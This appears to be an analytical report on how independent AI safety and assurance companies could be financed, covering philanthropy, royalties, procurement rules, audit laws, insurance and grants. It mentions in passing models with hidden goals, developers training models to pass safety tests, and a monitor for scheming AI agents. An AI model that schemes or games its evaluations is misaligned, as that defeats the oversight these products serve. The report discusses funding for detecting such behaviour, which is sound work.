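| 115 | 92 | 23 | 92 | 23 |
| Average: 60 | 48 | 12 | 52.3 | 7.7 |

The pension funds' average payout rises by $4.3 million, and the foundation's falls by the same amount. If all the money comes back after ten years, the pension funds' average payout amounts to a return of 2.7% a year instead of 1.8%. Their worst loss shrinks from half their money to three-eighths.

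If the pension funds would not have invested otherwise, the foundation has attracted $40 million at an expected cost of $4.3 million, or about $9 for every dollar given up. If they would have invested anyway, the foundation has given them an expected $4.3 million without attracting any additional capital.

A return of 2.7% a year is still far below a market return. Investors buy venture funds for the best outcome, which stays at $92 million even when the foundation takes the first losses. The foundation could also give up its share of the profit, which would raise the pension funds' average to $56.7 million, or 3.5% a year. Even if it gave them everything it was due, they would earn only 4.1% a year, because the companies return just $60 million on average. First-loss money can bring a fund up to a market return only if the fund is already close to one.

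When a foundation's money takes the first losses, the protected investors have less reason to watch the manager, who can then take bigger risks with the foundation's money. One remedy is to make the manager put some of her own money in the first-loss layer.

American tax rules allow foundations to use program-related investments to bring in private money. The Federal Register gives two examples in which a foundation does this with a deposit or a guarantee. According to the Federal Register, most program-related investments also benefit someone who doesn't need charity, which is allowed as long as that benefit is incidental to the charitable purpose. If pension funds took most of the gains from a popular AI security fund, their benefit would be hard to call incidental.

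### Repayment from royalties

A royalty is a share of a product's sales, so a charity that holds one can earn money without the company being sold or going public.

The best-known success is in treating cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. In 1998 the median predicted survival was 32 years, and few drug companies wanted to work on such a rare disease. Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model* reports that when its chief executive first phoned them, only two called back. In 2000 the foundation put $40 million into Aurora Biosciences, whose robots could test thousands of chemical compounds a day. Vertex Pharmaceuticals later bought Aurora and continued the work, and in 2012 American regulators approved Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the disease's underlying cause.

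The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation kept a right to royalties, which its nonprofit affiliate sold for $3.3 billion to Royalty Pharma, a company that buys such rights (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014). The foundation sold its remaining share in 2020 for $575 million and possibly another $75 million. It spends the proceeds on research and care.

Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion* puts the foundation's total funding for the Vertex programme at $150 million, so the 2014 sale alone returned 22 times the money. That figure excludes the foundation's less successful investments. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* reports that it eventually put $450 million into drug companies, which makes the return from both sales about 8.6 times. Even if the foundation had spent all $450 million in 2000, the 2014 sale would represent a return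 of about 15% a year.

In a study of 130 patient groups in a network that promotes this kind of funding, only 12% reported investing in for-profit companies, according to Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Matthew McCoy, one of the researchers, has seen no success on the foundation's scale since, and warns that nobody knows how many investments failed without publicity. The foundation was also unusually rich and had to wait 14 years for its big payment, which most charities couldn't do.

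Royalties give a charity a financial interest in high prices. Kalydeco cost about $300,000 per patient a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How the Kalydeco Deal Will Shape Philanthropy's Future*. The ethicist Arthur Caplan asked there whether the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could complain about the price of a drug it had invested in. The foundation's contracts restricted the companies to agreed cystic fibrosis research, so it had more control over how they spent its money than over what they later charged. A charity that earned royalties on AI safety certificates would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would earn more if more companies passed.

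A patent and regulatory approval can protect a drug's sales for years, but a test for AI models may be obsolete after the next release. Suppose a charity gives a testing company $2 million in exchange for 5% of sales until it has received $6 million. If sales average $15 million a year, the charity gets $750,000 a year and reaches $6 million in eight years. If the product lasts only three years, the charity gets $2.25 million. That would still be a decent result for a charity, and the company would be too small to interest most venture funds.

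### A nonprofit beside a fund

Halcyon has a nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, and a venture fund, Halcyon Ventures. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that the nonprofit's donors know they will get nothing back. The fund's limited partners hope for a profit, though he says nearly all of them share its mission. The fund raises money like any other venture fund, so only the nonprofit's money doesn't have to earn a return.

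That freedom is most useful before a company exists, when a venture fund would find it hard to justify spending its limited partners' money on people who might start a charity instead. Eric Ho was running another start-up when he began to worry about advanced AI. The nonprofit gave him and a colleague grants to leave their jobs, then introduced them to AI researchers at a retreat. They founded Goodfire, and Halcyon invested in its seed round. Kvist also received a grant before he started the AI Underwriting Company.

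McCormick estimates that between a quarter and a third of the fund's investments came through the nonprofit, and he has sometimes known the founders for more than a year before investing. He compares the nonprofit to the support staff of a large venture firm. The comparison is fair, except that donors pay for Halcyon's support staff, while large firms pay for theirs from their own fees.

Suppose Halcyon's nonprofit spends $300,000 helping ten people, one of them starts a company, and Halcyon's fund makes a $10 million profit on it. At the usual 20% share of profits, the fund manager gets $2 million and the limited partners get the rest. The nonprofit's donors paid to find the founder, but the nonprofit gets nothing unless the fund has agreed to share. Nothing suggests that Halcyon has broken any rule, and its donors may think a new safety company is reward enough. A fairer arrangement would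 give the nonprofit part of the manager's profit and let directors with no stake in the fund approve grants to likely founders. An unrelated Washington charity, also called Halcyon, kept its $5 million pilot fund for graduates of its fellowships in-house.

The nonprofit Halcyon Futures spent $1.7 million in 2024, including $185,000 on three grants (Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, which draws on tax filings). McCormick received $306,214 in total pay and benefits, or 18% of the spending, compared with a median of 15% for the highest-paid person at similar organisations (Lucido Data's *Halcyon Futures Inc*). High staff costs are to be expected, because most of the people Halcyon helps want introductions more than grants. But the filing lists McCormick as working 40 hours a week for the nonprofit, and he now runs the fund as well, so donors and limited partners have reason to ask how he divides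 his time.

He is also the fund's only general partner. At his previous firm, he says, most of the effort in a deal went into persuading the investment committee, and he enjoys not having one. Without a committee, the fund can back unusual ideas quickly, but he alone decides what counts as the mission. His advisers include the leaders of alignment research at Anthropic and of cybersecurity at Google DeepMind. Few people could give better technical advice, but these advisers should probably stay out of any decision about a company that evaluates their employers.

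### The alternative corporation

The Collective Intelligence Project wants to change the companies as well as the funds. Its brief for an alternative corporation lists eleven ways to finance or own an organisation and scores each from 1 to 9 for readiness. A perpetual purpose trust, which holds a company's shares to serve a fixed mission, scores 7. "Exit to community", in which ownership passes to a company's users, workers or other stakeholders rather than to a larger firm, scores 3.

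Capped returns score only 2. In the brief's version, the company must buy back an investor's shares at a price they agreed on at the start. For example, an investor might pay $1 million for shares that the company will later buy back for $5 million. The investor then has no further claim on the company's profits. This needs no outside buyer, but the company must find the $5 million, and a growing AI company would rather spend it on staff and computers.

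The brief describes itself as early work and names no company or fund that has adopted the whole design. Several of its parts are in use elsewhere, but OpenAI's move away from capped returns suggests the low score was about right.

### Who has the money now?

People and foundations that own AI shares could pay for all of these designs. After Anthropic's first day of trading, 1% of the company was worth $17.5 billion, or 500 times Mozilla Ventures' $35 million fund. Tallinn already spends his gains on AI safety, and Moskovitz and Tuna have moved shares worth billions to a nonprofit. Amodei has written that he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

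The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could do even more. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. A thousandth of that, $25 million, would be more than twice the size of the median new American venture fund.

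Money from a foundation that owns shares in a frontier lab can come with a serious conflict of interest. Suppose the foundation owns $10 billion of the lab's shares and invests $100 million in a company that tests the lab's models. If a harsh report cuts the lab's share price by 2%, the foundation loses $200 million, twice what it invested in the tester. The conflict matters even if the foundation never interferes, because the tester's founders can work out which results their backer would dislike.

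Apollo Research bans money from the labs it evaluates, and any sensible reading of that ban would cover the OpenAI Foundation. It is harder to say whether the ban should cover money from a lab's individual shareholders. Open Philanthropy, which helped to pay for Apollo's early work, got most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna while they owned Anthropic shares. There is no sign that this affected Apollo's judgments, but a ban on only the lab's own money would not cover such funding.

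Negrón and Resner propose funds that pool money from philanthropists and impact investors. A pooled fund could hire the technology specialists that most foundations lack, and it would keep running if any one donor left. A foundation with no AI shares, or a government that invests alongside it, could choose the evaluators, and donors with shares in the labs could pay for less sensitive work.

Pooling doesn't help much if all the donors' wealth is in AI. A crash in AI shares would shrink every donor's gifts at the same time, when assurance companies would also find it hardest to raise money elsewhere. Donors can avoid this, and much of the conflict of interest, by selling shares before they give. A donor who sells $1 billion of Anthropic shares and puts the cash into an evergreen fund gives up any later rise in the price, but the fund can pay for years of testing without needing Anthropic to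 do well.

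## Can government buying, audit rules and insurance create customers?

An independent auditor can run on donations for years, but it wouldn't need them if it had enough paying customers. Governments can help create those customers by buying safety products themselves, requiring AI developers to buy them, or making developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

Suppose a fund pays $2 million for 10% of a company that will sell for $200 million if it succeeds and be worth nothing if it fails. These numbers are invented and ignore fees and dilution. If the company succeeds, the fund's stake will be worth $20 million. With a 10% chance of success, the stake's expected value is $2 million, equal to the investment. If a government's promise to buy the product raises that chance to 30%, the expected value rises to $6 million, three times the investment.

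Most of that gain goes to people who invest before the promise becomes public. Afterwards, other investors can make the same calculation, and if they bid the price of the 10% stake up to $6 million, the expected multiple falls back to 1.

The promise could also make the company smaller. A start-up that spends years fitting its product to one ministry may have little to sell to anyone else. If success now means a sale at $60 million instead of $200 million, a 30% chance of success gives an expected multiple of 0.9, which is worse than with no promise.

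### Safety conditions in public contracts

Governments already buying AI can ask for evidence that it works safely. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls purchasing the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector.

American federal agencies have begun to do this, cautiously. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave them until March 2026 to add new terms to their contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppliers must aim for truthful answers and avoid ideological bias. But the memo does not ban any model, and suppliers need only explain how they built, trained and modified theirs, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.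 Lawfare, a legal website, objected that suppliers may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are exempt.

A supplier that can assess its own work doesn't need to hire an outside tester. In May, DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) passed the memo's requirements on to the department's contracting officers. At least one large agency has therefore added paperwork in response to the memo, but this isn't evidence of new sales.

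A newer clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, goes further. It took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may stop using it at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers more biased or less truthful. They must also report a material breach within 72 hours and document their checks on subcontractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

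A contractor can report a weakened safeguard only if it notices the change, so the clause gives it a reason to buy monitoring software. But none of these terms requires an independent audit, and GSA can run the tests with its own staff. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts in November, so any effect on sales has yet to appear. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some critics of earlier drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

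Contract conditions can also help the largest suppliers. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 10% for one with $5 million. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the clause and reduce compliance burdens that it thought would fall unevenly.

Small companies have had trouble reaching federal customers even without the new clause. Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates government-wide prices directly with software makers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, a price few start-ups could afford to match. GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The Maryland company will offer discounts on licences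 and pilot projects until September 2028, but agencies still have to decide whether to buy.

### Scoring bids for openness or human control

A government can also reward the kind of AI it wants when it compares bids. Ghosh and colleagues want public buyers to require transparency and a good fit with people's existing work, which would favour specialised tools over general chatbots. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) mentions a scoring system that would give more weight to bids in which AI complements workers instead of replacing them.

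Suppose a ministry awards up to 90 points for price and quality and 10 for openness. A closed system gets 84 points for price and quality and none for openness. An open system gets 78 and the full 10, so it wins by 88 to 84. A modest openness bonus can therefore decide a close contest without forcing the ministry to buy a bad product.

The ministry has to define openness carefully, or bidders will earn the points with little effort. GSA's clause usefully distinguishes "fully open" models, whose design, weights, code and training data are all published, from "open-weight" models, for which only the weights are published. Contractors have to apply the clause's foreign-control requirements to open-weight models but not to fully open ones. Most developers of open models keep their training data private, so few of their models would qualify for the exemption.

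This exemption makes fully open models easier to sell, but neither the clause nor the budget office's memo seems to give bids extra points for openness or human control. American federal purchasing therefore doesn't yet show whether such scoring works.

The best-known defenders of open models in this dispute were large companies. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to an earlier draft that might have excluded open-source AI. They have commercial reasons to object; Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models as well as closed ones. PSC also called some of the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. A developer that posts a model online for anyone to download may have no contract with the company that later sells it to the government, and no reason to sign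 one.

Human control is harder to score than openness. Harré leaves open how to use real data from organisations to measure whether people and AI do better together. Until someone can measure this, a ministry that awards points for human control would have to rely on bidders' descriptions of their own products.

Ghosh and colleagues add that specialised tools built on the same concentrated computing power would reproduce many of the same harms. A tool for nurses could score well on human control while running entirely on a frontier lab's model. A buyer who wants plural AI would also have to score the model and data centre behind the tool.

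### Promising to buy something that doesn't exist

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product if someone makes one that meets an agreed standard. The economist Michael Kremer was an early advocate of such commitments for vaccines. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Manufacturers agreed to sell to poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors' money roughly doubled what the manufacturers earned on the early doses.

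Kremer, Levin and Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Companies had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Not all of this was due to the commitment, because two of the vaccines were already close to approval when it began. It probably did more to persuade their makers to build factories and supply poor countries than to encourage the invention of new vaccines.

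AI safety products need both invention and buyers, but a standard for them is much harder to write than one for vaccines. Doctors can count how many vaccinated children fall ill, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a test can detect hidden goals in a model. Developers might also train their models to pass any test the standard describes.

A commitment could work for a narrower task. For example, a government could ask a trusted laboratory to plant secret flaws in a set of models. It could then promise $2 million a year for five years to each of the first three companies whose tools find 90% of the flaws. The promise would cost at most $30 million, and nothing if no tool met the target. The laboratory would have to keep changing the flaws, because a tool that finds the current ones may miss those that matter later. No government appears to have made a binding promise of this kind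 for an AI safety product.

### When the investor brings a customer

Small public contracts can also attract private investment, depending on how the government writes them. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) studied research contracts that the US Air Force gave to small companies, comparing companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The Air Force traditionally described the technology it wanted, but from 2018 it also ran "open" competitions, in which companies proposed their own ideas for meeting its needs. Winning an open contract made a company more likely to raise venture money and to win larger military contracts later. The traditional contracts had no such effect and mostly led to more small research contracts.

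This is encouraging for assurance start-ups, because an agency may not know which test it needs until a company shows it one. But the study concerns defence research contracts, and the military can spend much more on a successful product than most agencies that would buy AI audits.

In-Q-Tel offers start-ups both investment and a public customer. The CIA helped set it up in 1999 as an independent nonprofit that invests in start-ups whose technology could help intelligence agencies. It usually buys a small stake alongside private investors and pays the company to adapt its product for an agency. In-Q-Tel was an early investor in the data company Palantir and backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company in 2004.

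Besides cash, a start-up gains from this arrangement an understanding of what an agency needs, and other investors learn that a demanding customer has looked closely at the product. Because the payment covers only the adaptation, the company is also free to sell its ordinary version elsewhere rather than depend on one customer.

The famous successes are weak evidence about the average investment, though. Both companies also had other backers, and much of what agencies do with the products is secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the public got good value. An agency that owns part of its supplier also has a reason to keep buying a mediocre product, which would matter a great deal if the product were an audit.

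### Compulsory outside audits

*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) compares nine policies and judges that audits and assessments before release are among those likely to have the most impact. They also faced some of the highest barriers. At the time, most attempts to require them by law in the United States had failed because of industry opposition and the expected cost.

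Several states have since passed laws. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. For California, it uses Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) and a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

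| State | What the 2026 law does | Starting date | Who must buy an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires yearly outside audits | January 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| California | Sets up a voluntary system of independent verifiers and a register of auditors | January 2027 for the system, January 2029 for the register | Nobody, under these two laws |
| Virginia | Orders a study of licences for auditors | A bill could follow in early 2027 | Nobody yet |

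Only the Illinois law creates customers directly. It applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

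Few companies are that large. If ten developers qualify and each pays $5 million a year for its audit, the market is worth $50 million a year. An auditor with half of that market might sell for six times its yearly revenue, or $150 million. SAIF's usual stake after three funding rounds, 0.59%, would then be worth $885,000. That is almost nine times its cheque, but only about a third of the $2.5 million in SAIF's 25 first cheques. So the Illinois law could support a few good businesses without producing a company as large as a venture fund needs.

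The law gives independent funds an advantage. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so a start-up that sells shares to a frontier lab can't audit that lab. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, because accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. That should help specialists such as Apollo Research charge good prices, at least until accounting firms hire their own AI safety experts.

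California's register, by contrast, limits who can sell audits without making anyone buy one. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law, which could protect customers from incompetent auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because it feared a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, but it can easily afford an auditor, so its support is weak evidence of how the cost would affect a smaller competitor, although the Illinois revenue threshold would protect most small developers.

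A compulsory audit can become a box-ticking exercise. Hadley warns that turning ethical principles into technical requirements can encourage a "checklist" mentality. In Illinois the auditor checks a developer partly against a safety framework that the developer wrote itself, so a company may pass more easily by promising less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues, however, that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. Publishing the framework lets critics see its weaknesses, but it can't make the developer fix them.

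Weak enforcement can leave auditors with very few customers. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so a missing report didn't prove a violation. A frontier developer has less room to dispute whether it is covered, because that depends on its revenue and the size of its training run. But the Illinois fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than the $5 million audit in the example above, so developers will need other reasons to comply, such as their reputation.

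The European Union's AI Act covers many more companies, because it applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions as well as to general models. But not all of these companies will need an outside auditor, because developers can assess most high-risk systems themselves. The Act requires an outside body only in certain cases, such as AI built into some medical devices.

### Liability and insurance

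Liability law could create a market for the hypothetical testing tool, which costs $8 million a year but saves developers only $5 million while providing another $20 million in benefits to the public. If courts made developers pay for 15% of the public's losses, the tool would save developers another $3 million, bringing their total savings to the tool's cost. If developers had to pay a larger share, the company that makes the tool could charge enough to earn a profit.

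Harré mentions rules that would hold companies strictly or proportionally liable for harm done by the AI systems they use. Strict liability means the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The European Union has moved in this direction with a new product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, so it hasn't had time to affect demand. The Illinois law gives victims much less recourse, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

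Insurance can turn an uncertain risk of lawsuits into a known yearly cost, which companies can reduce by having their AI tested. If an insurer charges a company $1 million a year to cover its AI agents and offers 30% off if they pass an independent test, the discount is worth $300,000, so the company has a reason to pay $200,000 for the test. The insurer also gains if the test identifies safer agents. But insurers need records of past accidents to set such discounts accurately, and AI agents are too new to have many.

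Liability is weakest for the disasters that worry safety-minded investors most. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a company worth $5 billion has little more reason to fear a $100 billion claim than a $5 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers offered enough cover. The Illinois law counts $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as catastrophic. The AI Underwriting Company's largest policies, at $50 million, would cover 5% of that.

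### Britain's assurance market

Britain has tried to grow an AI assurance industry without forcing companies to buy its products. A 2024 market study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the government counted 524 companies that supplied AI assurance, of which only 84 specialised in it. The 524 companies contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy that year, an average of £1.9 million each. Large consultancies probably account for much of the total, so the typical specialist may contribute less than the average.

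The government's Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap followed in September 2025. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, cite its estimate that the industry could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to using AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The market study's projection of about £6.5 billion would need 18% a year. Investors should be wary of the larger figure because it assumes that the barriers will be removed.

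Karner and colleagues also cite a forecast that the global market will reach $276 billion by 2030. That is almost as large as the cybersecurity industry, which Ralston uses as his model and which took decades to reach $300 billion.

The roadmap plans better training, a small innovation fund, and a group of experts and companies to develop professional standards. These steps could help buyers recognise good work, but they don't oblige anyone to pay for it. Defence and policing are a useful test of demand because the government is the customer. Karner and colleagues reviewed official documents and held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers in 2025. They found real demand. Defence organisations lacked the staff to test everything themselves, and several officials didn't trust AI suppliers to assess their own systems. Some found the defence ministry's policy on dependable AI helpful in discussions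 about what to test.

Much of this demand never reaches start-ups. Intelligence agencies adopted AI before there was much of an outside market, so they built their own testing teams. The defence contractor QinetiQ runs tests at 16 military sites under a long-term agreement. Police forces can't describe secret work to the whole market, and tend to return to the few companies that have already passed security checks. Some assurance companies also focus too much on frontier models, when their customers need to test many simpler systems.

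Slow purchasing makes this worse. One official told the researchers that if the ministry bought AI as it buys tanks, "you'll get one model a decade". A start-up with 18 months of cash can't wait two years for a contract, even one it is certain to win. Short pilot projects don't solve the problem if the company can't tell whether a larger order will follow. Some contracts may also stop a company from keeping the rights to a tool it develops, which would prevent it from selling that tool to other customers.

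Karner and colleagues recommend certifying assurance providers so that buyers don't have to investigate each one from scratch. That could help an unknown company compete with a well-known one, as long as certification is quick and cheap.

### Demand that a new government can remove

The budget office's memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it. GSA can withdraw its clause because it is a policy that hasn't yet gone through formal rulemaking. Illinois may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule creates less work for outside auditors.

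The European Union has delayed some of the demand its AI law was supposed to create. Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the law has been amended and will now take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly postponed the rules without fixing this. Her criticism gives investors in auditing firms another reason to worry, because the rules could change again during the delay.

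Suppose there is an even chance that a new government cancels the purchase promise in the opening example. If cancellation would return the company to its original 10% chance of success, its overall chance is 20% and the expected multiple is 2 instead of 3. If the company has spent all its money preparing for the promised customer and would fail without it, the overall chance is 15% and the expected multiple is 1.5.

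The vaccine donors reduced this risk by signing legally binding agreements, which gave manufacturers more confidence to build factories. An AI start-up is unlikely to get such a firm promise, but it can avoid depending on a single rule. A good test of a model's safeguards could help a federal contractor meet its reporting deadline, an Illinois auditor check a developer's claims, and an insurer set premiums. A company that sells the test to all three would lose some customers after an election, but probably not all of them.

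## Can research grants, public computing and state investment close the gap?

A government contract or an audit law helps a company that already has something to sell. Before then, a government can pay for the company's research, let it use public computers for free, or put public money into the fund that backs it. Grants and free computing lower the company's costs, while state investment can change how a fund's investors divide the gains.

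### Paying for the prototype

Suppose a team needs $1 million to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. The tool has a 20% chance of working, and the company would then be worth $4 million. Investors would get back $800,000 on average, so they won't put in $1 million. With a $300,000 grant, they would need to put in only $700,000, and the investment would make sense. But if a working tool would make the company worth $6 million, investors would get back $1.2 million on average and would fund the whole project without a grant. A grant would then just add to their profit. Economists call this crowding out, because public money replaces private money.

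Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, tested which of these happens by studying 7,436 small companies that applied for energy research grants from the US Department of Energy between 1983 and 2013. The grants belong to the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which 11 federal agencies must fund with a fixed share of their budgets for outside research. A first grant of up to $150,000 pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is sound, and the government takes no shares in return. A start-up that raised $150,000 on SAIF's terms would give up at least 1.5% of the company.

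Companies that win grants are usually better than those that lose, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the programme's effect. Howell avoided this problem by comparing companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award, controlling for rank. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of awards, which averaged 1.7, so a company in second place could win one competition and lose another for reasons unrelated to its quality. Howell's estimates start in 1995 because she had no earlier rankings.

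A first grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. It also raised the chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. At $150,000 each, 100 grants would cost $15 million and lead to nine extra venture-backed companies, at about $1.7 million per extra company.

The effect on patents is less certain. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, puts the increase at about 250% after weighting patents by how often later ones cite them. The National Academies, summarising her 2017 version, give a figure of at least 30%. The 2019 report also found that winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant.

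Howell found little sign that grants helped companies by acting as a seal of approval. The officials' rankings didn't predict which companies would succeed, so investors had no reason to treat an award as good news, and nearly all of the 30 venture capitalists she interviewed agreed. The grants seem to have worked because they paid for prototypes. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to model and test its design. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, and its chief executive credited the testing. The programme therefore worked even though its officials couldn't predict which companies would succeed, something venture capitalists can barely do either.

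Winners of the first grant could apply for a second, larger one, worth up to $1 million, but it had no measurable effect on venture funding. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that almost 40% of the first winners never applied for the second grant. Companies that had already raised venture money were especially likely not to apply. The rules excluded companies majority-owned by investors and barred applicants from changing their business strategy. AI start-ups change their plans often, so a similar rule would deter many of the best ones.

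First-stage grants helped young companies most and did less for regular winners. The effect on a company's patents fell by about 20% for each earlier award it had won. Seven companies had each submitted more than 50 applications. Howell also found signs of crowding out among larger companies that won many awards. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore favor many small grants for new applicants over a few large ones for repeat winners.

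These results may not carry over to AI. The energy grants had their largest effects when venture money was scarce and in immature markets such as solar and wind. Cohen et al. (2026), who compare the programme across agencies, also describe energy as a field with thin private markets and long development times. AI security in 2026 has plenty of private money, so a grant to a company that protects chatbots would probably have a smaller effect than the nine percentage points Howell found. Tests for whether a model can help someone build a weapon have few paying customers, as wave power does, so grants for them may have a larger effect.

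### Who pays for AI safety grants?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI systems, with the first round of applications planned for spring 2026. If the government split the money into 100 grants of £110,000, and they worked as well as the American energy grants, nine more companies would raise venture capital.

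Much of the money may instead go to one public laboratory. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice from Britain's technology department, records a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax for the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The department chose the company without a competition. The laboratory describes the new centre as a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund's £11 million, only 5% is left for anyone else. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, listed the fund as active in July but named no recipients.

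There is a good case for spending the money this way. The government's roadmap cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could do harm. A trusted laboratory that checks these tools would help honest companies win business, and nine start-ups with prototypes couldn't provide those checks for one another. The centre gives the start-ups it works with expertise and help with trials, but they still have to find the cash to pay their staff.

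The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, runs a larger programme called the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. More than 800 applicants competed for the first round, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 winners share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. One winner is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It is working on a system with a built-in checker trained to have as little agency as possible.

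*The Alignment Project*, run by the AI Security Institute, spends most of its money on academic research, but it also offers recipients cloud computing and, for commercial ideas, the chance of investment from private funders. Its backers include SAIF and Halcyon's nonprofit. A mission-aligned fund could therefore meet promising founders after a grant has paid for their first experiments, much as Halcyon's fund benefits from its nonprofit's grants. The programme is now closed, and the institute doesn't expect to run a similar one in 2026, though it plans other grants for academics.

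The third scheme, the AI Safety Fund, began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Its latest round gave over $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients include universities, nonprofits and a few companies, such as the British firm Faculty AI, which is automating tests for biological risks.

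AI developers helped to pay for two of the three schemes.

| Scheme | Size | AI developers among the donors | Other backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | None | UK government |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, SAIF |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Three philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn |

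OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. A public institute runs the programme and outside experts review the proposals, so OpenAI has no obvious way to steer the money towards topics that suit it. The AI Safety Fund has less protection against such influence. The independent Meridian Institute managed it at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four developers founded, now manages the fund itself.

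One of the fund's grants went to Apollo Research, to build a monitor that looks for scheming by AI agents without access to the model's internals. Apollo's rules forbid it from taking grants from organisations it evaluates, and a grant from a fund managed by the labs' association comes close to that. Apollo could reply that the fund also contains charitable money, and that the call for proposals went out while Meridian was still in charge.

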